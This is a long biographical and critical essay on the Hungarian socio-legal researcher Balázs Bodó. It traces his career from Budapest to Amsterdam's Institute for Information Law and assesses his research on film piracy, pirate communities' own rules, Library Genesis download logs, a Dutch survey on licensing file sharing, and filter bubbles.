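# Balázs Bodó: professional biography, from piracy research in Hungary to the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam

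## Education, work in Budapest and fellowships in the United States

Balázs Bodó (born 1975) is a Hungarian economist and socio-legal researcher who studies how law works in society, using both social science methods and legal analysis. He holds the chair in Information Law and Policy, with special emphasis on Technology Governance, at the Institute for Information Law (IViR), part of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty. He joined in January 2013, according to IViR. Before that, he worked in Budapest for about fourteen years and was twice a visiting researcher in the United States.

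Much of the work from those years concerns copyright, the exclusive legal right to decide who may copy and distribute a work. This right belongs to authors, or to the publishers, record labels and studios that buy it from them. Piracy is copying or distributing works without the copyright holder's permission. In the 2000s, much of it took place through peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users exchange files directly between their computers. BitTorrent is the best-known method. File sharing can also be lawful, for instance when the author has agreed to it.

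### Economics, telecoms and a doctorate in media studies

According to Bodó's own account in IViR's 2015 *Curriculum Vitae*, he studied from 1993 to 1999 at the Budapest University of Economic Sciences, later renamed Corvinus University, and earned a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in economic policy and international relations. In 1997 he took a course in media and documentary film at Windesheim College in Zwolle, the Netherlands, on a scholarship from Tempus, a European exchange programme.

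Bodó was already writing about internet policy as a student. In 1998 he won prizes for two papers on universal service, the principle in telephone regulation that everyone should have access to basic service at an affordable price, wherever they live. "Understanding Universal Service" won the prize for best political science paper in his university's student competition. "Defining Universal Service on the Internet" won a special award in the economics section of the national student competition.

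That same year he joined T-Online, the content business of the Hungarian telecommunications company, and worked there until 2002 as product manager, senior project manager and research adviser. *Bodó Balázs*, a speaker's biography from the Barcelona centre for contemporary culture (CCCB), says he led the development of several commercial internet applications but does not name them.

The University of Amsterdam (2025) states in a biographical note to an interview about trust in technology that Bodó started out as a journalist in Budapest, but nothing else supports the idea that journalism was his first profession. His CV lists no post as a journalist. The closest role is at Tilos Rádió, a non-profit community station in Budapest, where he was an editor and board member from 1998 to 2008. CCCB also mentions the editorship. He did this early editorial work alongside a job at a telecom company.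 He also wrote for Hungarian magazines, but the earliest articles in his selective list date from 2003, when he was already teaching.

Bodó received his doctorate late, in 2010, from the programme in film, media and contemporary culture at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, with the highest distinction. His thesis, *Necessity knows no laws*, is a study of copyright pirates from the printing press to peer-to-peer networks. He lists no law degree. His legal training in this period consisted of a 2006 course on the foundations of American law at Georgetown University and the Oxford Internet Institute's 2007 summer school for doctoral students, held that year at Harvard Law School. This background is unusual for someone who now holds a chair in a law faculty, and it partly explains why he tends to ask how people respond to a law before he asks what it means.

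### The technical university

Bodó joined the sociology and communications department of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics in 2001, became an assistant professor in 2011 and left in 2014. He worked at the Center for Media Research and Education, known by its Hungarian initials, MOKK. Creative Commons (2008), in a description of its Hungarian partner, traces MOKK to a 2002 joint venture between the department and Hungarian Telecom, whose content business had employed Bodó. Economists, sociologists, linguists and computer scientists worked together there on the premise that understanding a technology's social effects requires knowing how it works, and that building a good application requires knowing how people will use it.

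Besides doing research, MOKK's staff developed an open-source program for analysing Hungarian word forms, another for translating between Hungarian and English, and Agyfarm ("Brainfarm"), a platform on which Hungarian academics could work together and publish. Bodó co-led Agyfarm from 2003 to 2005, on a grant of about $300,000. Before that he had led a research programme on e-learning worth about $800,000. He describes himself as a founding member of MOKK, but his CV dates his membership from 2004, two years after MOKK was founded. He was probably involved earlier, since Agyfarm was a MOKK project and began in 2003.

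Bodó taught undergraduates communications theory for economists, advertising cultures, the history of media and, from 2001 to 2007, a course on street art and public space. His graduate courses were closer to his later research and covered new media regulation and policy (2003–2008), media economics and network economics. He and B. Szekfű co-edited a reader for the network economics course in 2003. He also taught University of California students on their year abroad a course on four kinds of transgressor: the hacker, the pirate, the political protester and the writer of samizdat, the literature that people in communist countries secretly copied and passed on. In the 2007/08 academic year, he ranked 40th among about 1,500 lecturers in student ratings.

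From 2009 to 2012 Bodó also headed the university's master's programme in cultural industries, the businesses that produce and sell culture. He had helped to set it up, according to his Internet Policy Review author page, *Balázs Bodó*. In 2012 he taught a course on open-source cultures at Corvinus, and a textbook on the subject followed. In it Bodó (2013) argues that such cultures matter because they are a successful economic alternative and because they embody a radical political belief in free access to information. The book carries a Creative Commons licence, and by then he had been promoting such licences in Hungary for nine years.

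### Creative Commons Hungary

Creative Commons is an American non-profit organisation, founded in 2001, that writes standard copyright licences and offers them for free. Copyright normally reserves every right to the owner, so anyone who wants to copy a work has to ask. With a Creative Commons licence, the owner keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance on stated conditions, so copying the work within those conditions is not piracy. The organisation's slogan is "some rights reserved".

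For example, Ferenc Gyurcsány, then prime minister of Hungary, and his publisher released his book *Útközben* under the Attribution-NonCommercial-NoDerivatives licence. According to Creative Commons' *Hungarian Government Officials Supportive of a "Free(r) Culture"* (2006), anyone could download the book and share it non-commercially, provided they credited the author. The third condition, "NoDerivatives", forbids distributing altered versions.

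Bodó was project lead of Creative Commons Hungary from 2004 to 2013, at first together with Attila Kelényi of the publisher Kiskapu. The standard Creative Commons licences had to be adapted to Hungarian law before anyone in the country could rely on them. Two lawyers, Ágnes Dudás and Anikó Gyenge, led the legal side, so the adaptation was mainly their work and the public campaign was Bodó's and Kelényi's. The licences came out on 15 October 2005, at the close of a Budapest conference on new media and activism whose organising committee Bodó chaired. Creative Commons (2005) announced a launch panel that included its chairman, Lawrence Lessig; a state secretary from the Hungarian informatics ministry; and the senior lawyer of the musicians' collecting society, which collects royalties for its members.

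Part of the job was lobbying. When 25 European culture ministers met in Budapest in November 2005, the Hungarian minister, András Bozóki, told them that copyright often limits access to culture and that Europe should rethink the system. Creative Commons later publicised the speech as a sign of official support. That support may well have been sincere, but the campaigners had helped to produce it. Just after the meeting, Bodó sent the project's mailing list a message titled *cc és az állam* ("CC and the state", 2005), in which he thanked the minister's advisers and reported that the team had worked with them for weeks to get free culture onto the ministers' agenda in some form.

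Bodó's main argument was about small languages. Hungarian works have a small market, and he called free licences "essential tools to maintain the cultural heritage" of marginal cultures such as Hungary's, because they make works legally accessible as well as technically available. When the band Nomada released its remix of Roma music under one of the licences, Creative Commons (2006) quoted him as saying that the band was returning the music to the community it came from. The licences depend on an owner who is willing to grant them, so they don't help with an old film whose owner refuses or can't be found. By March 2007 Bodó was lecturing in Chicago on how file-sharing networks preserve culture in Hungary.

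### Advisory posts

From 2007 to 2010 Bodó was special adviser to the director of two public collections: the national data repository, a gateway to the digital holdings of Hungarian cultural institutions, and the National Audiovisual Archive, which keeps copies of Hungarian broadcasts. From 2010 to 2015 he was a member of the national copyright expert council, a panel that courts and authorities can ask for an opinion on copyright questions in their cases. The University of Amsterdam's *Prof. B. (Balázs) Bodó* page describes his advisory work only in general terms, as advice on digital archives, content distribution, online communities and business development.

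In 2011 and 2012 Bodó led a study for the Hungarian Intellectual Property Office on blank media levies in Europe. These are small charges on blank discs and other storage media that compensate rights holders for private copying. Bodó researched piracy and the office is in charge of copyright, so the paid commission suggests that Hungarian officials considered him an expert and did not much mind his sympathies.

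### Stanford, 2006–2007

Bodó spent the 2006–2007 academic year at the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School on a grant from Fulbright, the US government's academic exchange programme. In October 2006 he gave a lunchtime talk there called "Robin Hood Digital". His posts on the Center's blog are the best guide to what he was thinking about at the time, though they are short, informal arguments without data.

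In January 2007 Bodó wrote about two artists whom the public had accused of theft, the street artist Shepard Fairey and the music producer Timbaland. He argued in *How public opinion on artistic practices changes* (2007) that both were doing what such artists are supposed to do, "low-level cultural recycling", but the public's reaction bothered him.

Bodó's March 2007 post *It's not the technology, stupid* starts from the literary historian Martha Woodmansee's account of writers in eighteenth-century Germany, who tried to live from selling books to a growing middle class before the necessary laws and commercial arrangements existed. Bodó saw a similar lag in his own day. He had always thought of the conflict over file sharing as one between law and technology, but now saw it as one between a social practice, which the technology had merely revealed, and an outdated legal and economic framework.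 Because file sharing had spread without any advertising or sales effort, he argued, it must have met an existing need, the wish for instant access to everything at the lowest possible price. He concluded that any measure against piracy will fail if it leaves this need unmet.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. The spread of a free product without advertising shows that people want it, but not whether they had always wanted it in the same form, or how many of them would pay a modest price for an equally convenient lawful service. Answering these questions requires measurement, and Bodó had not yet done any that he could cite.

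*Copynorms* (2007), from the same month, deals with the gap between copyright law and social norms, the unwritten rules people follow. Bodó thought legal threats had completely failed to change what people considered acceptable. He wanted a compromise in which file sharers would respect an author's explicit request not to share their work. His example was the cartoonist Gary Larson, who had written an open letter asking fans to take his drawings off their websites. Bodó thought the letter had worked, since Larson's cartoons did not circulate widely, but he gave no figures and did not compare Larson with cartoonists who had never made such a request. Drawing on the legal scholar Mark Schultz, he recommended building lasting communities, treating people fairly, giving them a chance to comply, and leaving enforcement to the fans.

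From 2006 to 2009 he also worked on the idea in practice, as co-leader of the Hungarian part of P2P-Fusion, an EU-funded project to build a file-sharing system in which fan communities could follow rules suggested by the author. In May 2007, towards the end of his stay at Stanford, he discussed online communities and their social effects with David Levine on the programme *Hearsay Culture*. The recording is listed as Levine's *Balasz Bodo on the Social Impact of Online Communities*. He then returned to Budapest but remained affiliated with Stanford as a non-residential fellow until 2012.

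### Harvard, 2012

Bodó's second Fulbright grant was for the Berkman Center for Internet and Society at Harvard University. When the center announced its 2012–2013 fellows, it described his project as a book on the voluntary, "bottom-up" intellectual property regimes of file-sharing communities. In these regimes, people who ignore copyright agree among themselves not to copy certain works, and they enforce the agreement. The project returned to the Larson question, but Bodó was now studying rules that pirates had already made, whereas in 2007 he had hoped such rules could be built. He had begun this work before he reached Harvard, giving talks on "the constitution of pirate republics" in Szeged in February and at a Wikipedia conference in Berlin that summer.

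The grant covered only the autumn of 2012, though some biographies give the fellowship as 2012–2013, after the academic year. In October Bodó presented the work at the University of Pennsylvania as "Set the fox to watch the geese", and it was published under the same title in 2014 as a chapter in a collection on piracy. His 2015 CV lists no book on the subject, so the work seems to have led to the chapter instead. He was also turning to other subjects that autumn. In November he spoke in Chicago about pirate libraries, online collections of books that their operators offer without permission, and in December he spoke at a Harvard symposium about the future of libraries in general. He was in Amsterdam a month later.

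## Research on piracy from historical sources and server records

At Stanford in 2007, Bodó argued that file sharing meets a need that lawful sellers leave unmet, but he had no measurements to support this. Over the next thirteen years he looked for evidence in the history of the book trade, the records of file-sharing sites and the server logs of a pirate library. The evidence only partly supported his argument. People do use pirate sites to get what lawful sellers don't offer, but they also download films that are showing in cinemas, and the pirate library's most intensive users were in rich countries.

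### Pirates in the book trade

Bodó's 2010 thesis was about "the role of copyright pirates in the cultural ecosphere", in the words of its subtitle. In 2011 he published a Hungarian book, *A szerzői jog kalózai* ("Copyright Pirates"), and, in English, a short history of book piracy. He cites both in "Set the fox to watch the geese", the chapter from his Harvard period, where he sums up the historical argument that pirates supply books to readers whom the lawful trade neglects, and sometimes to readers whom a censor wants to keep away from a book. But pirates also depend on the trade's survival, he argues, so they often agree on limits to what they copy.

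His example is eighteenth-century Germany, which had no common copyright law, so a printer in one state could often reprint a book from another without breaking any local rule. According to the historian Reinhard Wittmann, whom Bodó quotes, even the fiercest opponents of reprinting thought it justified if the original publisher had raised prices, given booksellers poor discounts or broken the trade's code of conduct, or if the reprint was sold only in regions where nobody could buy the original. Publishers who overcharged or ignored part of the country therefore lost the trade's sympathy, and pirates served the customers instead.

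Early printers also saw that unlimited copying would ruin them all, so they agreed among themselves what was fair. The economic historian Zorina Khan calls such arrangements "synthetic" copyright. Copyright statutes gradually displaced these agreements, which survived mainly in marginal communities, such as concert bootleg traders. Bodó thinks the internet brought them back because informal agreements could adapt to new habits faster than laws bound by international treaties.

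The comparison is weaker because, as Bodó noted elsewhere, pirates before the internet wanted profit and many file sharers do not. A printer who agreed not to copy a rival's titles could expect the same in return. File sharers have no titles of their own to protect, so if they hold back, they must have another reason.

The English history closes *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (Karaganis, 2011), a long report on music, film and software piracy. About thirty-five researchers worked on the report for three years, mainly in Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Bolivia. They found that a CD, a DVD or a copy of Microsoft Office cost five to ten times as much relative to local incomes in Brazil, Russia and South Africa as in the United States or Europe. They concluded that piracy is better understood as a failure to offer affordable legal copies than as a failure of law enforcement,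 much as Bodó had argued about the German book trade.

### Film downloads in Hungary, 2008

The Hungarian film study, which Bodó carried out with Zoltán Lakatos of Eötvös Loránd University, was his first large test of the idea against data. It appeared in Hungarian before the fuller English version. In *Theatrical Distribution and P2P Movie Piracy*, Bodó and Lakatos (2012) distinguish two reasons for downloading a film, "substitution", where the downloader could have seen it lawfully but chose the free copy, and "shortage", where no lawful copy was available.

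Hungary was a good place to look for a shortage of films in cinemas. After the state stopped paying for a dense network of village cinemas in 1989, the number of screens fell by 90% within a decade. By 2006, 99% of villages had no cinema. The remaining cinemas were increasingly multiplexes in shopping malls, showing mostly popular American films.

In May and June 2008, Bodó and Lakatos followed bitHUmen, nCore and Independence, three of the most popular Hungarian BitTorrent trackers, which are servers that connect people who want a file with people who have it. They wrote software that repeatedly saved the pages any member could see, including lists of who was downloading what, and they estimate that they reconstructed the traffic with 99% precision. They collected the data without the consent of the sites or their users, because administrators either did not keep such records or would have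 refused to hand them over. They collected nothing that could link a profile to a real person, and they publicly told the file-sharing scene that research was under way. They then matched the films with a guide to every cinema screening in Hungary since 2000, box office figures and ratings from the Internet Movie Database.

The records cover 59,793 users and 652,559 downloads. Of the 3,619 films on the three networks, 74% had not been shown in a Hungarian cinema since 2000, if ever, and these films accounted for 53% of downloads. Only 152 films were in cinemas at the time, but they accounted for 24% of downloads. They averaged 1,042 downloads each, compared with 129 for films not shown in cinemas since 2000.

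Bodó and Lakatos conclude that shortage matters more than substitution, partly because 28% of users downloaded only films that were not in cinemas at the time, while 8% downloaded only films that were. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because users in these two groups downloaded few films, averaging 2.6 and 1.3 respectively. The remaining 64% downloaded both kinds and made 93% of all downloads. About three-quarters of all downloads were of films not in cinemas, so someone who picked a single film at random would fall into the "shortage" group about three times as often as the "substitution" group, whatever the motive.

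A larger problem is the definition of shortage. The researchers had no title-by-title data on DVDs, television or online rental, which they say kept them from settling the question. A film that left the cinemas in 1999 counts towards shortage even if every video shop in Budapest had it. Conversely, a film showing in one Budapest cinema counts as available to a user in a village 200 kilometres away, because most users did not reveal where they lived.

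The study is more convincing on which films get pirated. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to predict which of 182 films then in cinemas would appear on the networks. The best predictor among the cinema data was the number of prints the distributor had sent out, with a standardised effect of 0.43, about twice that of tickets sold (0.21). They treat the number of prints as a stand-in for the marketing budget, which they could not observe. If that is right, some of the distributors' advertising for a film also promotes the pirated copy.

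For films still in cinemas, novelty was the only significant predictor of downloads until the researchers added genre to the model, which showed that violent films were also downloaded more. Once a film had left the cinemas, its age no longer mattered, but its IMDb rating and the number of prints did. These models cover only the 449 films with full cinema data, so they leave out films never shown in Hungarian cinemas, which are the films most likely to have been in short supply.

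During the two months, cinemas sold about 1.65 million tickets to films that were also on the networks, and users downloaded those films about 157,000 times, or slightly less than once for every ten tickets sold. Bodó and Lakatos call this "far from the apocalypse" that the industry described. They admit that they undercounted downloads because they monitored only three networks, and nobody can tell from such records how many downloaders would otherwise have bought a ticket. They also see an opportunity for small film industries. Hungarian art-house films receive subsidies for production but little for marketing, so pirates tend to overlook them too. They suggest that public policy could use file-sharing networks to find these films an audience.

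### Rules that file sharers make for themselves

Download records contain little about why people share some works and hold others back. For "Set the fox to watch the geese", Bodó therefore joined and took part in closed file-sharing sites, which admit only registered members. He also interviewed key members, telling them that he was a researcher. When he tried to take the entrance interview for an exclusive music site, a program rejected him at once because the site had banned all of Hungary. The site's stated reason was that too many users there took without giving, traded in access or cheated.

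Bodó describes three communities that restrict the copying of certain works, and he hides their names:

| Community | Members | What members may not share |
|---|---|---|
| International site for film enthusiasts | 30,000 | Mainstream Hollywood and Bollywood films, and films whose producers have asked for removal |
| Hungarian far-right site, since closed | A few thousand | Nationalist works in the first six months after release |
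| Site for ethnic Hungarians in Transylvania | 50,000 | Music and films by artists active in Transylvania, unless the artist agrees |

The Hollywood ban at the first site was a matter of taste and had little to do with copyright. Moderators forbade everything by Steven Spielberg but allowed the Coen brothers' films from before 2001. An administrator told Bodó that producers usually wanted a film taken down until a certain date or until it had broken even, and that the site had sometimes given them upload credit to leave it up. Some of these producers were users themselves, and the credit let them download more, because many closed sites require members to upload in proportion to what they download.

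Bodó offers two explanations for why people who already ignore copyright law, and who are hard to catch, would accept such limits. The first starts from the collection of shared files, which members value and which would decay if everyone only took from it. Closed sites protect it with upload quotas, quality standards, forums and moderators. Bodó compares them to the communities studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed how people can manage a shared pasture or fishery without an owner or a state in charge. Respecting a producer's wishes may be another way to protect the collection, because it helps the sites avoid legal action. The second explanation, which Bodó calls more utopian, is that members understand that they depend on artists being able to earn a living.

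The second explanation fits the two Hungarian-language sites better. Members protected artists they felt close to, such as local rock bands. If they had mainly feared lawsuits, they would have first protected the big American studios, which sue. This also limits how much such rules can help rights holders like a California film studio, since a Transylvanian file sharer has no reason to feel loyal to it.

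Bodó nevertheless calls these restrictions "probably the most effective enforcement mechanisms up to date" and recommends that rights holders experiment with them. He warns that when the authorities close such a site, they also destroy the only rules its members obey. The warning is reasonable, but the claim about effectiveness goes beyond his evidence. He picked three sites because they had rules, and did not measure how often members broke the rules or whether anyone bought the protected works as a result.

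### Library Genesis

Bodó's longest-running study of piracy concerns pirate libraries, which he also calls shadow libraries. Library Genesis (LibGen), one of the largest, began in Russia and specialises in scholarly books and textbooks. By May 2019 its catalogue had more than 2.3 million records. A New York court ordered its anonymous operators and the operator of Sci-Hub, a similar service for journal articles, to pay $15 million in damages.

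In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Eurozine*, Bodó traced the Russian collections to scholars and other enthusiasts who began digitising their own books and swapping the files in the 1990s. *Central and Eastern Europeans in Pirate Libraries* (Bodó, 2015) argues that readers had learned under communism to circulate texts with few resources and under hostile conditions, and that after the transition they used that knowledge to build free libraries. LibGen's founders also had larger ambitions. *The Genesis of Library Genesis* quotes an anonymous administrator who expected that free scientific books would "dramatically" improve education for the poor.

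That history appeared in *Shadow Libraries* (2018), by Karaganis, Bodó and colleagues, alongside a statistical chapter. For that chapter, *Library Genesis in Numbers* (2015), Bodó compared the catalogue with what readers could get lawfully and analysed download logs from 2012. Most of the popular titles were on sale in print at Amazon, so LibGen was not mainly a source of unobtainable books. But cheap electronic copies were much scarcer, and the books that people downloaded cost significantly more than those they didn't. Price and convenience seemed to explain much of the downloading.

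If so, one would expect the poorest countries to rely on LibGen most. But a 2016 report in *Science*, which used data from Sci-Hub's founder, had already found many users in rich countries too, as Bodó (2019) recalled in *The science of piracy, the piracy of science*. With the data scientists Dániel Antal and Zoltán Puha, he tested the expectation on a much larger set of LibGen logs.

#### The logs and the countries

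In 2015, an anonymous administrator of one LibGen mirror, a site that offers the same collection from its own server, gave Bodó its logs, which recorded the time, book number and internet address of each download. Bodó, Antal and Puha analysed them in *Can scholarly pirate libraries bridge the knowledge access gap?* (2020). They replaced the addresses with locations and removed obvious automated traffic and traffic from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. This left 16.1 million downloads over 135 days between September 2014 and March 2015. Daily traffic on the mirror had more than tripled in three years.

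| Country | Downloads | Per day per million inhabitants | World rank per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,683,353 | 39 | 49 |
| India | 1,272,124 | 7 | 131 |
| Germany | 765,170 | 69 | 19 |
| China | 580,808 | 3 | 158 |
| Greece | 237,657 | 163 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 189,747 | 83 | 14 |

India comes second in total downloads but 131st per inhabitant. To separate the effect of income from that of internet access, Bodó and colleagues fitted a model to 190 countries:

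log(expected downloads per inhabitant) = a + b₁ · log(GDP per inhabitant) + b₂ · log(population) + b₃ · broadband subscriptions

They used quasi-Poisson regression, a method for counts that vary more than a simple random process would produce. It gives the same estimates as ordinary Poisson regression but wider margins of error, to account for the extra variation. The estimate of b₁ was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.10, whereas it would be negative if poor countries used LibGen to make up for bad libraries. At the same population and level of broadband access, a country twice as rich as another would have about 44% more downloads per inhabitant.

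When the researchers let the effect of income differ between groups of countries, it was close to zero in high-income countries and clearly positive in low-income and lower-middle-income ones. They suggest that when a poor country spends more on universities and research, its number of readers grows faster than its library budgets, and the new readers turn to LibGen. In a rich country, extra money is more likely to pay for lawful access. This is plausible, but the researchers compared different countries at a single time and did not follow any country as it grew richer.

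#### European regions

Within the European Union, the researchers had better statistics and could analyze downloads by region. Downloads per inhabitant also rose with income there, but the share of researchers in the workforce mattered more. One additional percentage point in that share was associated with roughly twice as many downloads.

Income has only a weak effect when the team counts downloads per researcher, arguably the better measure for a scholarly library, and the effect disappears when they add survey data on public libraries. Downloads per researcher were lower where more people visited a library, and higher where more people said they stayed away because the local library was poor. Regions that spent more on research also had fewer downloads per researcher in most versions of the model. These results support Bodó's older view that people turn to pirates when lawful access is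 bad, though the team treats the library results with caution because the survey had few respondents in each region.

The team uses another model to support its claim that richer regions download more even when the density of researchers is the same. This model uses total downloads and does not control for population, so differences in region size may account for part of the result.

#### What one mirror's logs can show

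Logs have a clear advantage over surveys because they record which book went where and when, while surveys rely on people to remember and admit to breaking the law. But Bodó's team could not tell whether a book was downloaded by a student, a professor or a company engineer, whether that person could have borrowed it, or whether anyone read it. The team also had no logs from the other mirrors, whose users may have lived elsewhere.

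Some of the errors probably exaggerate the main finding, the gap in use between rich and poor countries. In countries with slow connections, people share copies of the collection on hard drives, which no server records, so the logs understate use in poor countries. People who connect through a virtual private network (VPN) appear to be wherever its server is, often in a rich country. The researchers mention the local copies, the VPNs and the age of the data as limitations. LibGen is mostly in English, which may explain some of the low figures for China and Indonesia. The gap is large enough that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it, but the logs from this mirror are not enough to work out how much they explain.

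#### Open access

The finding bears on open access, the movement to make scholarly work lawfully free to read. LibGen is in effect an extreme version of it, since anyone with an internet connection can get almost any book in the collection for free. If readers in poor countries still use it less, price is not the only obstacle. Bodó and his colleagues call open access "hardly a panacea", and IViR wrote in its summary of the paper that "equality in access does not translate into equality in use". To benefit from free books, a country also needs universities, paid research posts and people with time to read. The researchers knew this at first hand, and wrote that scholars in the poorer parts of the academic world often hold a second or third job.

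Low use per inhabitant in a poor country may mean that it has few scholars, and those few may depend heavily on free books, so the argument does not count against open access as such. But the paper does undermine the administrator's hope, which Bodó had partly shared, that free books would be enough to close the gap. In 2015, the year he received the logs, he signed an open letter titled "In solidarity with Library Genesis and Sci-Hub". Five years later he and his co-authors called their initial assumption about poor countries "somewhat naïve".

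In 2023, Bodó published a chapter in Hungarian on grey markets in the political economy of AI, and in December 2025 he gave a talk on openness and inequality.

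## The move to Amsterdam and joint research on copyright and news

Bodó joined the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in January 2013, directly after his autumn at Harvard. One university page dates the move to 2012, but IViR, his CV and his own university biography all give 2013. IViR studies the law on information, including copyright, privacy and media regulation. In July 2014, at IViR's 25th anniversary conference, Bodó and João Pedro Quintais, a copyright researcher at the institute, organised a panel on whether the time for legalising file sharing had passed.

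Bodó's first post was on "Copyright in an Age of Access", a project funded by NWO, the Dutch research council, on alternatives to copyright enforcement. IViR says he arrived on a Marie Curie fellowship, an EU grant for researchers who move to another country, but the record for the fellowship project, *Informal Media Economies*, gives its dates as 25 October 2013 to 24 April 2015. The fellowship brought the university €143,756. In 2014 he turned down a research fellowship at Queensland University of Technology, and in 2015 he became a research scientist at IViR. His IViR CV also lists two of the institute's summer courses under education, copyright in 2014 and privacy in 2015.

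The fellowship continued the Harvard work. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Bodó planned to map the values and self-made rules of people who exchange media informally, to guide copyright policy. His main conclusion, in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, was that heavy use of pirate sources is a strong sign of failures in the legal market. He also credited pirate scholarly libraries with closing the development gap within the EU. His later study of Library Genesis found that people in richer European regions downloaded more per head, which fits badly with that claim.

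### Charging for file sharing instead of forbidding it

If piracy is a sign that the legal market has failed, one possible remedy is an alternative compensation system, which would legalise private file sharing in return for a surcharge on internet subscribers' monthly bills. A central organisation would collect the money, estimate from a sample of users which works people were downloading, and pay the rights holders accordingly. The levies on blank discs that Bodó had studied in Hungary work similarly, but in most countries they don't make it legal to copy from pirate sources.

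Most of the proposals came from legal scholars, and the few economists who took an interest were sceptical. They objected that a fixed fee replaces market prices, which normally adjust to demand, and that people who never download anything would have to pay it too. The central organisation would also have to divide the money without knowing exactly what people had used. Supporters could answer that enforcement was expensive and not working. Neither side had good evidence on what the public would pay.

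Bernt Hugenholtz, who led the NWO project, and Quintais worked on the law. Bodó, Joan-Josep Vallbé of IViR and Christian Handke, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, tested public demand using a list of design options based on Quintais's legal analysis. The three published their main result in 2015 in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, under the title *Going means trouble and staying makes it double*.

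#### The experiment

In November 2013 the researchers surveyed the LISS panel, a representative sample of the Dutch population that fills in online questionnaires every month. Of 6,216 active members aged 16 or over, 4,986 took part. Each respondent chose twelve times between two versions of the scheme, with the option to reject both. The versions differed in what users could do with the works, which works the scheme covered, how soon new releases became available, whether anyone monitored downloads, how artists and companies split the money, and the price, from €5 to €30 a month. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to consider either a compulsory or a voluntary scheme.

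This is a discrete choice experiment. It resembles shopping more closely than a direct question about what people would pay, and it gives them less opportunity to answer strategically. The analysis used a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing option j from a set is

P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

where V_j adds up the estimated value of the option's features and subtracts something for its price. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price converts it into euros. In the compulsory version, adding films and television to music was worth about €9 a month to the average respondent, and anonymous monitoring of downloads was worth about minus €4. A guarantee that artists would receive at least half the money did not make the scheme more attractive, and in the compulsory version it made it slightly less so.

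Handke and colleagues then took the most popular music-only version and predicted how many people would prefer it to the existing situation:

| Monthly fee | Would accept, compulsory scheme | Would accept, voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| €10 | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| €15 | 32.9% | 32.7% |
| €20 | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| €25 | 22.4% | 22.7% |
| €30 | 18.2% | 18.6% |

To get an average they rounded everyone down. A person who would accept €10 but not €15 counted as willing to pay €10, and a person who refused €5 counted as willing to pay nothing. For the compulsory scheme this gives

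5 × (0.453 + 0.389 + 0.329 + 0.273 + 0.224 + 0.182) ≈ €9.25 a month.

The fee needed to replace the music industry's income was much lower. Rights holders earned about €143.6 million from recorded music in the Netherlands in 2012, and about 7.25 million households had internet access. If the organisation kept 5% for its costs, the break-even fee would be

143.6 million / (12 × 7.25 million × 0.95) ≈ €1.74 a month.

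The researchers concluded that any compulsory fee between €1.74 and €9.25 would leave both rights holders and users as a group better off, even assuming that nobody would buy recorded music any more.

#### How far to trust the €9.25

Most respondents would reject the scheme even at €5, so a compulsory fee at that level would benefit users only as a group, in that the keen minority would gain more than everyone else would lose. The 18% who accepted €30 account for almost three-fifths of the €9.25 average.

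The answers are also stated preferences, so people said what they would choose without having to pay. In two reviews of such studies, people overstated what they would pay by a factor of 3.1 to 3.3 on average. Handke and colleagues point out that their finding would hold even if people had overstated by a factor of about 5.3 (€9.25 divided by €1.74). Overstatement tends to be small for small sums but grows with the amount, so the people who accepted €30, who affect the average most, probably gave the least reliable answers. Another bias may have lowered the average, since young people were less likely to take part and older people, who were less keen on the scheme, were over-represented.

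I would put more weight on the low break-even fee than on the estimated gain of over €600 million a year.

The low fee is calculated from industry accounts and the number of households, but the estimated gain depends on what people said they would pay, as do the estimates for the voluntary scheme. The voluntary scheme would raise the most money at about €23.40 a month. At that price, roughly a quarter of households would join, and rights holders would receive more than three times their 2012 income. The remaining households would have no licence, and many would presumably continue to copy illegally.

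The researchers left out setup costs, legal obstacles and the details of dividing the money, and they did not claim to have made a conclusive case for the scheme. In a summary for a general audience, Handke, Bodó and Vallbé called for real trials. When they collected their data, Dutch law did not clearly forbid private copying from pirate sources. A later ruling established that the Dutch levies do not cover such copies, which should make a licence more valuable. But streaming subscriptions, then a small part of the market, now give many listeners most of what the scheme would have offered, so the 2013 answers are a poor guide to demand today.

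### Filter bubbles

Bodó's next large collaboration was with Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at IViR, who had won a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research. Helberger's project, PersoNews, was about news personalisation, in which software uses data about each reader to select their news. IViR's lawyers worked on it with the university's communication scientists. Amsterdam Science Park reported that Helberger was appointed University Professor of law and digital technology from November 2019.

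The best-known fear about personalisation is the "filter bubble", a term that the activist Eli Pariser introduced in 2011. The worry is that if software shows people only what suits their existing views, they will meet fewer opposing arguments, drift towards extremes and lose the common experiences that a democracy needs. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling, Bodó, Helberger and two other colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (2016).

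The review separates self-selected personalisation, where people choose news they agree with, from pre-selected personalisation, where an algorithm chooses for them, often without their knowledge. Extensive research on self-selection showed that people do favour such news, and American studies linked one-sided news consumption to more extreme views. But the effects were small, people who used a lot of partisan media also used more mainstream news than average, and most Europeans still relied on traditional sources, especially public television. The American results may also not apply to a country like the Netherlands, which has more than ten political parties.

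There was much less research on algorithms. Few news sites personalised their pages, one study had found that personalisation changed about 11% of Google search results, and nobody had studied the long-term effects comprehensively. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded that there was "no empirical evidence that warrants any strong worries", but that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source.

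For algorithms, this means only that nobody had yet shown any harm. One of the arguments for reassurance is also weak. The review infers from the low click rate on targeted advertisements, between 0.1% and 0.5%, that software predicts people's interests badly, but it also acknowledges that people may ignore even well-chosen advertisements.

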